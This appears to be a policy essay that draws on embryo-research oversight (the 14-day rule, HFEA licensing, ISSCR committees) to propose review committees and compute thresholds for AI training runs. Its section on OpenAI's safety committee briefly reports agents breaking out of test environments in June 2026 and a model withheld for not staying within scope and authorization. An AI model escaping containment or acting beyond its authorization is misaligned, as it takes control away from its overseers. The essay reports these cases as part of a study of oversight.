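In *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, Lewis and Holm (2026) point out that a gap remains because committees usually review one protocol at a time. A laboratory could develop placental tissue under one protocol and a model of the womb lining under another, both exempt from specialised review, and later combine them with an embryo model. Lewis and Holm suggest requiring scientists to consult the committee when they plan a step that would make an embryo model substantially more complete.

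AI developers also build systems in parts. One team trains a base model, another prepares thousands of hacking exercises for reinforcement learning, and a third writes software that lets the model act on its own. Each project may look routine, so a committee that saw only separate applications could approve all three without discussing the autonomous hacking system they would produce together.

### What the committees were like in practice

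There is little evidence about how well these committees worked. In 2007 the philosopher Anne Hiskes and Krysten Brown, a doctoral student, approached 118 institutions for a national survey. Douglas-Jones reports that 30 took part and that only four answered the question about having a lay member, with two saying they had one and two saying they did not.

Two years later, representatives of 13 Californian institutions compared their experiences at a workshop. According to CIRM's *Advancing the Field* (2009), the institutions had no great difficulty filling the committees. Stanford had so many projects that it built an electronic system for applications. The committees limited their workload by meeting in full only for research with embryos, eggs or certain transplants into animals, and by giving work in a dish a lighter review.

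Participants complained mainly about duplication. Several committees could examine the same documents about the same cell line and reach different conclusions, so participants wanted a shared list of approved lines. They did not say how often committees had disagreed. Most large institutions also faced three sets of rules, from CIRM, the state health department and the NIH. Some institutions applied the strictest rule to everything, while others followed their funder's rules. Participants thought the confusion raised costs and might prevent some research.

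Participants disagreed about whether the overlap was useful. Some thought the stem cell committee often repeated the IRB's work for no benefit, but others gave examples of problems that one committee had caught after another missed them. These were the views of people who ran the system, and nobody had counted the problems caught or the months lost. Still, their views suggest that a second review is most useful when it covers different questions from the first.

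In 2013 Douglas-Jones interviewed 18 members of stem cell and other ethics committees at three universities. She had hoped to watch the committees at work but did not get access. At a private university on the east coast, the committee kept its members' names off the internet, and its administrator recalled death threats in the early days. A lawyer on the committee objected to its confidentiality rule. She thought the university had appointed people like her to protect the public from "scary things", yet the rule would stop her from telling anyone about them. One interviewee said there was a lot of emphasis on protecting the scientists and keeping "things from going public".

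Death threats are a good reason to keep reviewers' names secret, and secrecy can also make reviewers more independent. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* reports that when Oregon Health & Science University reviewed a project to edit genes in embryos, it set up extra panels and kept their members' names from the research team. The reviewers could then criticise the project without pressure from the scientists who had proposed it. However, a rule that stops members from reporting a danger protects the institution rather than the reviewers.

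The case for separate committees weakened in 2009, when the NIH began checking the consent behind each new cell line and listing the approved ones. In 2013 the Stanford law professor Hank Greely proposed moving the committees' daily work to existing boards. He suspected that the committees had prevented abuses, but he did not base this on a count of cases.

Lomax, in *CIRM Supporting a Remarkable Experiment in Research Ethics*, replied that the committees were still useful and said he had given examples of them acting to enforce CIRM's rules. He worked for the agency that required the committees, so he was hardly neutral. Mary Devereaux and Michael Kalichman, of the University of California, San Diego, made the better argument that solving past problems does not prepare anyone for new ones, and embryo models proved them right within a few years.

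The committees still exist in a reduced form. Brown University now assembles its committee only when there is something to review, according to the university's *Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight (ESCRO) Committee*. The ISSCR no longer insists on a separate committee and prefers one thorough review to several overlapping ones, as long as the reviewers have the right expertise.

### A public question in expert hands

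Benjamin Hurlbut, who has written a history of American debates about embryo research, makes a more basic criticism. As Douglas-Jones recounts it, he argues that bioethics bodies used the authority of science to decide which kinds of public argument were appropriate, separating reasonable disagreement from what they regarded as confusion about what an embryo is. If a committee begins by describing a five-day embryo as a ball of undifferentiated cells, a citizen who calls it a human being seems mistaken about biology, although she is making a moral claim that no experiment can refute.

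The only person who described himself as a layperson in Douglas-Jones's interviews had two degrees from the university whose research he was reviewing, and a friend had brought him the invitation to join the committee. He was told he could have reservations about stem cell research, but that the research was allowable "within bounds" and the committee would discuss the bounds. He could therefore help decide how scientists did the research, but not whether they should do it. He thought an ideal process would ask people in churches and clubs for their views, which his committee did not do.

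Defenders of the committees can reply that a small panel was never the right place to settle the moral status of the embryo, and that California voters had already decided to fund the research. Lomax and colleagues describe eight public meetings on the rules, more than 125 written comments and 78 formal responses. At further meetings around the state, people most often raised the use of women's eggs for nuclear transfer. The final rules gave egg donors unusually strong protection, including free treatment for medical complications.

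This is a good answer for California, although Lomax and his co-authors were describing their own agency's consultation. It works poorly for a state where nobody had voted on the research and a university committee met in private. It also suggests a sensible division of labour, in which elected bodies or voters set the main limits and committees apply them to projects.

AI committees would face the same temptation to concentrate on what experts can measure. Engineers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, so they will readily discuss that. But a committee of engineers could easily leave out the question of whether a company should build a system meant to replace most office workers, because they have no test for it.

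### Safety committees inside AI companies

Two state attorneys general and a lawsuit have made a good deal public about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, after it had begun training its next frontier model. The original members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee would oversee. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members OpenAI named were a co-founder of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. They brought useful experience, but none was there to represent the public in the way a lay member of a stem cell committee is.

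**Appointment.** Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, reported that in September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors ran companies that were significant customers of OpenAI.

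The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and the committee. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment gives the committee a more independent member, but the government loses his help with testing models, because he also advises CAISI, the federal AI testing body, and will now stay out of all its model evaluations.

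The committee oversees OpenAI's safety processes for both developing and releasing models. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. These briefings can happen only once there is a model to evaluate. OpenAI has not publicly said which "safety and security" decisions need the committee's approval, so outsiders cannot tell whether starting a training run is one of them.

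Fortune (2025) reported that the committee could halt the release of a model it considered unsafe. Kolter later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. This is a more active record than the HFEA's, though a company can accept a delay more easily than a refusal.

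Its power over training is much less clear. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model further once it reaches a "critical" level of ability in areas such as cyberattack. A Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached that level, and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes the group as made up of OpenAI staff. OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level in the summer of 2026, then restarted its largest run on August 28. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI then rated Astra as critical without first updating the framework to specify the safeguards for such a model.

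In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower policy to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this policy, but according to Not For Private Gain, the policy omits the promise to stop development. OpenAI kept that promise in the other document, which is harder to enforce. Some Californian universities, by contrast, had dealt with overlapping rules by following the strictest one.

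A committee of part-time directors cannot make urgent decisions. On June 27, 2026, during the incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Someone on duty must be able to stop a run immediately, and the committee should hear about it afterwards.

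The two formal delays became public because Kolter testified in court, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details. In September 2026 the company was more open about its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reported the decision, and *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

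Other developers have organised oversight differently. In 2023 Anthropic described a trust whose members own no shares in the company and would eventually choose most of its directors. This gives outsiders some influence over who runs the company, but choosing directors is very different from reviewing a particular training run. Google DeepMind has relied on councils of its own senior staff.

### A draft committee for AI

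An AI review committee could have nine voting members. Three would come from the developer, one each from the teams that train, secure and test its models. Four would be outside specialists in machine learning, computer security, biological weapons, and law and ethics. The other two would represent the public. As at the HFEA, insiders would be a minority, and nobody who had made a career in the field could chair the committee.

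A regulator should appoint the six outsiders for fixed terms, so that the developer cannot dismiss them. They should own no shares in any AI developer. The same six could review every developer's runs, with the three company seats changing with each applicant. This should be manageable with a full-time staff, and it would take fewer independent experts than a separate committee for each company. It would also reduce the risk of opposite conclusions about similar runs.

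The committee could use three classes based on those of 2005:

| Class | Training runs it might cover | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed after notification | Further training of an approved model, within limits the committee has already accepted and with no new kind of data or method | The developer sends its plan; the committee has ten working days to ask for a fuller review |
| Allowed after fuller review | A run larger than any the committee has approved; the first large-scale use of a new training method; training in cyberattack or advanced biology; safety research that makes a model misbehave on purpose | The developer justifies the run and agrees stopping points; the committee decides whether it may start and whether it may pass each stopping point |
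| Not allowed for now | Training in cyberattack with a known route to the open internet; a frontier run that AI agents manage and no person can stop | The committee cannot approve the run |

The classes depend on what the developer intends to do, which it can state in a plan, rather than on how capable the model turns out to be. The classes would still need frequent revision. The committee could move a project from notification to fuller review on its own authority, but a legislature, or a regulator after public consultation, should decide what goes on the forbidden list.

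The committee should also keep a registry of each model's origins, much as stem cell committees record where a cell line came from. Each entry would list the base model, the main data sources, any other models whose outputs the developer used for training, and the committee's decisions about the model. The registry would help the committee notice when a developer was combining apparently routine projects into something that needed fuller review.

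Outsiders should be able to learn how often the committee refuses applications. A British voluntary code for embryo models, published by the Progress Educational Trust with Cambridge Reproduction, provides for an oversight committee and a public register of approved projects. A register of approvals alone would not show refusals. An AI committee could publish the number of applications, conditions and refusals every three months, and its reasons once they no longer revealed commercially sensitive or dangerous information. Its members should be free to take urgent concerns to the regulator without the company's permission.

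A developer could set up most of this now without a new law, but it could also abolish the committee as soon as the committee refused an important run. Agreements with state attorneys general could make that harder. California and Delaware used their power over OpenAI's restructuring to obtain commitments about its safety committee. They could also have asked for a review of training plans, but they would have much less leverage over a company that did not need their consent to restructure.

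## Deciding which projects need review, and changing the limit later

In British embryo law, the definition of an embryo determines which work needs a licence, and the 14-day rule sets a limit that no licensed project may pass. A compute threshold works like the definition, in that a developer who crosses it takes on extra duties, but no law now in force caps the size of a training run.

### Why fourteen days

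An American ethics board proposed the limit in 1979, and Warnock's committee recommended it to Parliament five years later. According to Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*, at least a dozen countries have made it law. In the United States, scientists follow it as a professional standard.

About two weeks after fertilisation, a faint groove called the primitive streak appears on the embryo. It shows where the head-to-tail axis will run, and cells passing through it form the layers that later become skin, muscle and gut. Until then, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to say it is already one particular individual. It also has no trace of a nervous system, so an experiment cannot cause it pain.

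These facts made day fourteen a reasonable choice, but other days were possible. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days to Warnock's committee, because early neural development begins then. Others wanted to stop at about one week, when an embryo would start to implant in the womb. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, by the group that revised the ISSCR's guidelines in 2021, calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and describes it as a compromise between people with strong and conflicting beliefs. The rule gave people who were uneasy about the research a firm stopping point, while allowing scientists about twice as much time as they could then use.

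The 1990 Act forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days at the latest, not counting any time the embryo spends frozen. This time limit makes the rule easy to enforce, because an inspector can rely on the dates in the laboratory's log instead of judging whether a faint mark is a streak. A scientist can also tell, before thawing any embryos, whether a planned experiment would break the law. The limit is somewhat inaccurate, since the laboratory must stop after fourteen days even though a slow-developing embryo may not have a streak by then.

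### Embryos without fertilisation

The definition of an embryo caused far more trouble. The 1990 Act applied to "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", but in nuclear transfer no sperm meets the egg, so fertilisation never takes place. Parliament had tried to prevent cloning in 1990 by banning replacement of the nucleus in a cell of an embryo. But the scientists who made Dolly put the new nucleus into an unfertilised egg, which the ban did not cover.

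Lawyers advised the government in 1997 that judges would look to the Act's purpose and treat a cloned embryo as covered. But in a debate recorded in Hansard (2001), Baroness Knight of Collingtree, who opposed all human cloning, listed people who had warned ministers that the law had a gap, including a former Attorney General and a member of the HFEA.

Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the ProLife Alliance, took the question to court. On November 15, 2001, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2001), Mr Justice Crane ruled that a cloned embryo was outside the Act because there had been no fertilisation. He acknowledged that the government had a "powerful case" and that people would naturally call the organism an embryo, but he kept to the Act's literal words. Quintavalle opposed embryo research, but the ruling he won meant that anyone in Britain could now make a cloned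 embryo without a licence and use it in an experiment or place it in a woman.

The government brought in an emergency bill eleven days later. An Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, had said he intended to clone a baby, and the day before the debate an American company announced that it had cloned a human embryo. The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) contains a single offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison: placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation".

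The bill avoided the word "cloning". Lord Hunt, the health minister, explained that such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science. Like the phrase "any other means" in the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, the bill's wording covered techniques not yet invented. It also left no gap between the bill and the older Act, because the HFEA's rules applied to embryos created by fertilisation and the bill banned placing any other embryo in a woman.

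Knight pointed out that the bill did not stop anyone from putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, and that it left research on cloned embryos unregulated. Other peers complained that the government had allowed a single day for all stages and had not waited for a select committee that was about to report on cloning. The Lords still passed the bill unamended. The Commons took it up three days later, according to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, and it became law on December 4, 19 days after the ruling.

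The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), Lord Steyn held that courts should generally treat an Act as "always speaking" and apply it to present-day conditions. BioNews' *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* notes that the Court of Appeal admitted to straining the language, whereas the law lords said that the phrase about fertilisation was not part of the definition.

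It took sixteen months and three courts to establish that the Act covered cloned embryos. British judges could apply it to them because they were willing to interpret the Act in light of its purpose. The drafters of an American AI law should not rely on judges to do the same. If a statute covers a model that a company "trained" with a certain amount of computing power, a judge may well decide that it does not cover a model made by combining two smaller ones.

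Parliament rewrote the definition of an embryo in 2008. It removed the reference to fertilisation and included an egg undergoing any process capable of producing an embryo. It also had to change when the 14-day limit starts, because the limit had been counted from the day when "the gametes are mixed", which never happens in cloning. Parliament also replaced the 2001 offence with a list of what doctors may place in a woman, so a new technique is prohibited by default. A "permitted embryo" comes from an ordinary egg and sperm, and nobody has altered its DNA or added cells to it.

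The 2008 wording still applies only where there is an egg. Embryo models grow from stem cells, so present ones fall outside the Act, and a British laboratory needs no HFEA licence to make them. The day count does not suit them either, because a model has no day of fertilisation and may begin at a stage that a real embryo takes a week or two to reach. The ISSCR's working group gave this as a reason for not applying the 14-day rule to models. According to Scientific American, some scientists observed the limit anyway because they were unsure what their colleagues would accept.

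BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* reports that the society has since banned scientists from using embryo models to attempt ectogenesis, the growth of a baby outside the womb. Some scientists want a limit based on visible features, such as the closing of the neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. A feature is a better guide to development than a date, but a committee reading a protocol can't be sure when the feature will appear.

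### The limit begins to matter

For 26 years the 14-day rule did not constrain researchers in Britain, because human embryos died in the dish after about a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one in New York, kept embryos alive for up to 13 days, then ended the experiments to comply with the rule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, held a workshop on the limit soon afterwards. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* quotes Jonathan Montgomery, the council's former chair, who thought Parliament was unlikely to consider changing the limit without a much clearer scientific case.

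Scientists went on to make that case. Other laboratories had grown monkey embryos for about 20 days, which suggested that human embryos could also be grown for longer. Researchers knew little about the third and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail and the organs begin to form. In May 2021 the ISSCR removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. A review committee could now consider such a project if the country's laws allowed it and the public broadly supported it.

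Most of the working group wanted to extend the limit. Others replied that scientists had only just reached the second week and should first show the public what the original compromise had produced. The group acted when it did partly because the society reviews its guidelines only every five years. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the steering committee, acknowledged that the society had not consulted the public, partly because of the cost and time.

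According to an article published by the Royal Society of Canada, the International Society for Stem Cell Research should not have dropped the 14-day rule before any public debate, since countries with no embryo law could become havens for the research. It adds that people might equally want to discuss a shorter limit. The objection about timing is a good one, because the society asked national academies and regulators to start a public conversation only after it had removed its own prohibition.

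*The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) bases its case for a longer limit on what science needs. Embryos grown in a dish are crucial for studying the first four or five weeks after fertilisation, because researchers can rarely obtain miscarried or aborted embryos from that period. For later stages, they have other sources. This is a practical reason to stop growing embryos after four or five weeks, but it would weaken if scientists found something useful to learn from growing them in week six.

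The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the HFEA proposed the same maximum in 2024. Under the HFEA's proposal, described by BioNews (2024), scientists would apply case by case to grow embryos past day fourteen. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that Parliament would also have to change or remove the reference to the primitive streak. Otherwise every experiment would still have to stop when the streak appears, around day fourteen.

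On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that there was a strong case for a maximum of 30 days. The neural tube normally finishes closing at around day 28, so the extra two days would let researchers see it finish. Scientists who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a particular time limit for each project, so one might get 18 days and another 25. The HFEA would enforce the limit as a condition of the licence.

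The council drew on a public dialogue with more than 200 people. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes how 129 of them joined community discussions and about 100 others met six times in early 2026 to question specialists. The organisers did not ask participants to vote on the options. Most participants in the second group wanted a fixed limit in law but disagreed about where to put it. They opposed any research past the point at which an embryo could feel pain.

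That justification differs from the old one. The 14-day rule kept scientists from studying the very beginnings of a nervous system. A 30-day rule would let them do so, based on the view that an embryo cannot feel anything until much later. That view is well supported, but the public would be accepting a new justification as well as a longer limit.

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the old limit was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that the limit restricted almost nothing when people agreed on it, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they could reach it. She adds that the public heard about the benefits of an extension from scientists, who stand to gain most directly. Norah Fogarty of King's College London replies that the council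 deliberately sought out people who are usually left out of such debates.

Smajdor is right about the sequence, and the same would probably happen in AI. A cap would be easiest to agree on if no developer expected to reach it for several years. As developers approached it, they would argue for raising it, and they would be the main source of information about what everyone was losing because of it. But the 14-day rule did restrain people. The 2016 teams destroyed embryos they might have kept growing, and a decade later British law still forbids anyone to go past 14 days. The ISSCR's own prohibition, which no statute enforced, lasted five years after 2016.

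### How to count a training run

Regulators chose training compute because it was once a fairly good proxy for what they cared about. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that larger runs produced more capable models in a roughly predictable way, and needed scarce chips and electricity that a government could monitor. A compute threshold also limited the burden to a few rich companies.

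The usual estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Take a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data:

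6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This run uses twelve times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the American threshold of 10²⁶ by a fifth. If the developer cut the data to 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the American rules would not apply, although the model would be almost as good. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, training it on the original amount of data would take only 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

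The estimate covers only pre-training, and a good deal of a model's ability now comes from elsewhere. Suppose our model writes 10 trillion tokens while attempting problems during reinforcement learning. Writing them takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is then 2 × 10²⁶ if the law counts everything and 1.2 × 10²⁶ if it counts only pre-training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data in the total, so a legislature can solve this part of the problem by careful drafting. But the total still doesn't show whether the extra training taught the model to write poetry or to break into computers.

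Computation during use is harder to include. A model can often solve a harder problem by producing a long chain of reasoning before it answers. At two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from our model takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a 100,000-token answer takes a hundred times as much. The training total is the same in both cases. Caputo argues that the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover this source of ability.

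A small model can also be trained on a large one's answers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by our large model takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Including the compute used to generate those tokens, the total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. The small model may match the large one in the skill that worries the regulator, though it will not match it in everything.

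Better methods cause the same problem more gradually. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train now will take 4 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would then be below both thresholds but just as dangerous. Meanwhile, as chips become cheaper, more companies will cross the fixed thresholds with models that are far behind the frontier.

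### Other ways to choose what to review

A regulator could judge a model directly by what it can do. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model because of its "high-impact capabilities", regardless of its training compute. This is the best test of danger, but it is the least suited to review before training, when a model's capabilities can only be forecast.

Spending is easier to establish in advance, since a company has budgets and contracts for its chips. Suppose the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The run takes 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks, and uses 83 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour it costs $167 million, well above the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $83 million and falls below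 the threshold. A company that owns its chips also has some choice over how much of their cost to assign to one model.

A law could instead require any developer above a certain size to submit all its significant training projects, including reinforcement learning and small models that learn from large ones. This would remove most of the reasons to split a project or stop just below a threshold. But company size is a poor guide to danger. A new firm with a clever method and little revenue would escape review, while a large bank training a fraud detector might have to apply.

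| Trigger for review | What a reviewer can check beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned size of model and data; chips reserved and for how long | Misses efficient models and computation at the time of use |
| Capability | Forecasts only | There is no model to test yet |
| Spending | Budgets and chip contracts | The same run gets cheaper every year |
| Size of company | Last year's accounts | Misses new companies |
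| Kind of training | The developer's description of its data and methods | Depends heavily on the developer's honesty |

A large advantage of compute over the alternative measures is that hardware limits how much a company can use. The 50,000 chips in the example cannot perform more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations in ten weeks, however well the engineers use them. A reviewer who knows how many chips a company has booked, and for how long, can calculate the largest run it could carry out. President Biden's 2023 order made use of this limit by also covering data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a centre could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days at full speed.

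A compute cap is harder to apply than the 14-day rule, partly because a developer can resume training after stopping. While a laboratory has to destroy a research embryo when it reaches the limit, which ends the experiment for good, a developer can save a model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stop, and continue from the saved copy next month under another name. The compute count therefore has to be cumulative across all later versions of the model, which is another reason to keep the registry of models proposed in the previous section.

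No single trigger is good enough, but a law can combine several. It could require review if a run exceeds a compute threshold, if the developer is a company above a certain size, or if the training is of a specified kind, such as teaching a model to find security flaws. The compute threshold would then mainly catch newcomers. Applicants whose projects turned out to be routine could use a quick notification procedure like the one stem cell committees had for work in a dish.

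### Ways to revise a limit

Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into an Act, so only another Act can change it. That has given scientists and the public a rule they could rely on for 36 years, but passing a new Act is far too slow a way to update an AI threshold that better training methods can make obsolete in two or three years. Parliament banned reproductive cloning in 19 days because almost nobody in either House wanted to allow it, but few choices about AI thresholds will get that much agreement. A law written so quickly is also likely to leave gaps like the ones Knight described.

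A legislature can let ministers or a regulator make some changes. Under British embryo law, ministers can forbid further uses of embryos by regulation, but they cannot extend the 14-day limit. The 2008 Act also lets them widen the list of permitted embryos, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass on through DNA outside the nucleus. They used that power in 2015 to allow a treatment that combines DNA from three people.

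Even a narrow power can reach further than its drafters expect. While the 2008 bill was before Parliament, *Loophole in Embryology Bill could allow cloning without new legislation* (Henderson, 2008) reported in The Times that ministers would be able to permit some form of reproductive cloning by regulation if it could prevent this kind of disease. The government had admitted this to the newspaper. Parliament votes on such regulations but cannot amend them, which was one of Knight's complaints about the rules on research purposes that Parliament approved in January 2001.

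AI law already relies on this sort of delegation. Caputo notes that the Commission must keep the EU's criteria in line with the technology, and that under Biden's order the Secretary of Commerce was to replace its thresholds. President Trump revoked the order before that happened. Even a regulator that keeps this power may act too slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, and a regulator takes eight months to issue a new threshold, the threshold will be about twice as high as it should be when it takes effect.

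A formula would avoid the wait. The law could, for example, set the threshold at a tenth of the compute in the largest run that any developer had reported. This would keep review focused on the frontier and the number of covered companies small, without anyone having to choose a new threshold. However, if the largest run grew tenfold, the threshold would too, and models that had needed review the year before would no longer need it, although they would be no safer.

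Expiry dates are meant to force a decision, and the ISSCR's five-year cycle did so in 2021, perhaps too soon. They don't guarantee reconsideration, since Congress renews the Dickey-Wicker Amendment almost unchanged each year. The default if nobody acts matters more. If a compute threshold lapses and leaves no rule behind, a developer can avoid review by keeping the legislature deadlocked until the date passes. If the old threshold stays in force during a deadlock, more models will escape review as training becomes more efficient and capable models need less compute. A better default would lower the threshold by a fixed proportion each year until the legislature or regulator chose a new one, which would give developers a reason to want a decision.

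Under the Nuffield Council's proposal, Parliament would set the outer limit and the HFEA would set a stricter one for each project. This division is a useful model for AI. A statute could fix an absolute cap and the starting thresholds for review. The regulator could lower the thresholds or extend review to new kinds of training at short notice. These changes would last up to a year while it consulted on permanent rules. Only the legislature could raise a threshold or the cap, by a vote. Each approval would set a maximum for compute within those limits.

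## Judging an application before the model exists

When Kathy Niakan applied to edit genes in embryos, she could describe her materials, her procedure and when the experiment would end. She didn't know what an embryo would do without the OCT4 gene, and wanted to find out. The HFEA didn't need to know in advance either, because her team would have to destroy every embryo by day fourteen whatever the result.

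An AI developer can describe its chips, data and methods about as well as Niakan described her laboratory. Like her, it doesn't fully know the result in advance, but it intends to keep, use and sell the model. How much this uncertainty hampers a reviewer depends on how well developers can forecast a model's capabilities.

### Loss follows a curve

Loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, is the easiest thing to forecast. The developer trains a few small models by the method it plans to use for the large one, then fits a curve to their results. A common choice is

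loss = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the training compute, the floor is a level that no amount of compute can get below, and a and b are constants estimated from the small models.

Suppose the loss floor is 0.50, and runs of 2 × 10²², 2 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP end with losses of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.84. The excess over the floor is 0.47, then 0.40, then 0.34, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 0.85. Two more tenfold increases bring the excess to 0.25, so the forecast loss for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 0.75. The small runs together use about 1% as much compute as the large one. If the floor were 0.40, the same results would give a forecast of 0.74, so an error of that size in the floor barely changes a forecast this far beyond the small runs.

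OpenAI used this method for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes an accurate forecast of the model's final loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Such a curve holds only while the method stays the same, and companies keep changing their methods. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support his proposal for common limits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much more recent model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

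*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, examines how quickly loss fell across 13 models. OpenAI had measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the old trend by nine months would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives nearly 0.12.

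The change may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it's right, OpenAI's engineers could have predicted the drop from their trial runs, but outsiders with only the public record could not. An application should therefore include the results of the trial runs as well as the forecast.

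### Particular skills are harder to foresee

A reviewer can't tell from a loss of 0.75 whether the model will be able to break into a bank. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's post linked a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and predicted further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. As quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast of "transformative capabilities" has much the same problem, because it is too vague for a reviewer to decide which precautions to require.

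Developers can forecast some of a model's skills. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But on another test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, and then GPT-4 did very well. Extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

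Reinforcement learning causes the largest errors in predicting a model's capability from its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between about 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

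Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. A low forecast loss is therefore a good reason for a reviewer to demand more precautions, but a high one is no reason to waive them.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress happens outside pre-training. Among reasoning models with published weights and the same loss, ability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Loss can also change course when ability does not. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 even though two indices of ability stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes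 a METR note that tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

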